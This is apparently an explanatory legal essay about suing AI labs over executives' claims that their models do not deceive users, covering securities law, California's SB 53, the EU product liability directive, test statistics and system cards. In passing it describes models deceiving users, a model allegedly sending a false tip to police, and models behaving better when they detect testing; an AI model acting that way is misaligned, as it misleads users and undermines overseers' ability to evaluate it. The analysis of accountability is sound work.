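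If the same claim about the model's honesty appeared in a prospectus, investors could sue once someone documented a deceptive answer. They would still have to show that the falsehood was material, which would be easier if banks or hospitals bought the model because it was supposed to be honest. In Europe, a patient who took a dangerous dose of a drug on the model's advice, after it falsely assured him that it had checked his records, would not have to prove that the model deceived him. The wrong dose could make the product defective even if it was an innocent mistake, and the executive's claim would support the patient's argument that people were entitled to trust the answer.

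The prediction about scientists is too vague to test without knowing which scientist and which parts of the job it covers. Investors would have the best case if internal results showed that the lab did not expect to come close to fulfilling it. The safe harbor could protect the same prediction on an earnings call once the company had been public for a while.

The prediction is not about catastrophic risk, so it would not by itself violate SB 53. It could still be evidence against a lab that tells the public its models are unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, because a model that can do a virologist's job might well give a terrorist expert-level help. The lab could answer that its safeguards would prevent this, but it would need evidence that they work.

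Of the three statements, the warning about a catastrophe is the least likely to violate SB 53. The executive said only that one "could" happen, and "this technology" may refer to AI in general rather than the company's own models. The warning is also consistent with a published assessment that the risk is low, since an unlikely event can still happen. A reassuring statement is much more likely to break the law, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the executive to avoid the subject altogether. A large developer can only partly follow that advice, because SB 53 requires it to publish its risk assessments.

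Under the EU directive, a general warning does not make an unsafe product safe. A specific warning could also weaken one of the company's defenses. Unless a member state has removed this defense, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The company could hardly make that argument if its chief executive had publicly described the same defect. A warning that the model sometimes invents drug doses would be specific enough to weaken the defense, but a remark about "a catastrophe" is too general.

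### Proving that a claim about behavior is false

"Our model does not deceive users" could mean that the model never deceives them or that it rarely does. If it means never, one good example proves the claim false. If it means rarely, a plaintiff needs to know how often the model deceives users, and a collection of alarming screenshots cannot show that. The investors who challenged GM's "safer than a human driver" claim had a similar problem, because they had no figures for human drivers.

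Even thorough testing cannot show that a model never deceives anyone. If a lab runs n independent test conversations and finds no deception, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no deception, that limit is about 1 in 1,000. If people have 100 million conversations with the model a day, that result is compatible with up to 100,000 deceptive conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. An executive who knew only about these tests could safely say "we found no deception in 3,000 tests", but would not have nearly enough evidence to say that the model "does not deceive".

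A company's claim is easier to verify if it includes a number. When Anthropic released new models in September 2026, it said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The parties to a case could check that figure against logs if they agreed on what counted as an intervention and which older model to compare. The figure would support only the claim about interventions, because fewer interventions do not necessarily make a model safer or more honest.

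The plaintiff also has to define deception, because a wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies say an Anthropic model was the source of a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. If the falsehood was deliberate, the incident is good evidence that the model can deceive people. But the model might have drawn a bad conclusion from the information it had, and the police were not its users. Its written reasoning could help show whether the falsehood was deliberate, although such reasoning does not always reveal what produced an answer.

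Labs change their models often, sometimes without changing the name, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. A deceptive conversation in December may therefore prove little about a claim the executive made in June. A plaintiff needs to know which version produced the answer and which version the executive was describing. If the lab has since withdrawn the model, outside experts may be unable to reproduce the answer, so a plaintiff's lawyers should ask the company early to preserve the model and its logs. The EU directive reduces this problem for injured users because a manufacturer generally remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control.

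Behavior in testing is also imperfect evidence of behavior in public use. Bonta says OpenAI omits or removes safeguards from models during its experiments, so a deceptive answer in such an experiment does not prove that the released version would answer the same way. Tests can also miss misbehavior, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and testers may not think of the situations in which it misbehaves. A claim about how a model behaves with users is best tested on a representative sample of real conversations, but the company holds those records and has to protect its users' privacy.

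Executives' claims are often simpler than their companies' own reports. Labs usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the problems they found. SB 53 lets a developer make its required disclosures about a new model in a system card. If the card reports that the model gave deceptive answers in 0.5% of tests, the company will argue that it told the public the truth, and the plaintiff will argue that the chief executive knew about those results but told the public something else.

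Judges will probably treat the card as they have treated Tesla's disclaimers, giving it more weight in investor suits than in consumer cases. SB 53 does not specify whose understanding matters, so a court would have to decide whether a statement can be misleading when the correction is in a long technical document on the company's website. In any of these cases, the card would make it much harder for the executive to argue that saying "does not deceive" was reasonable.
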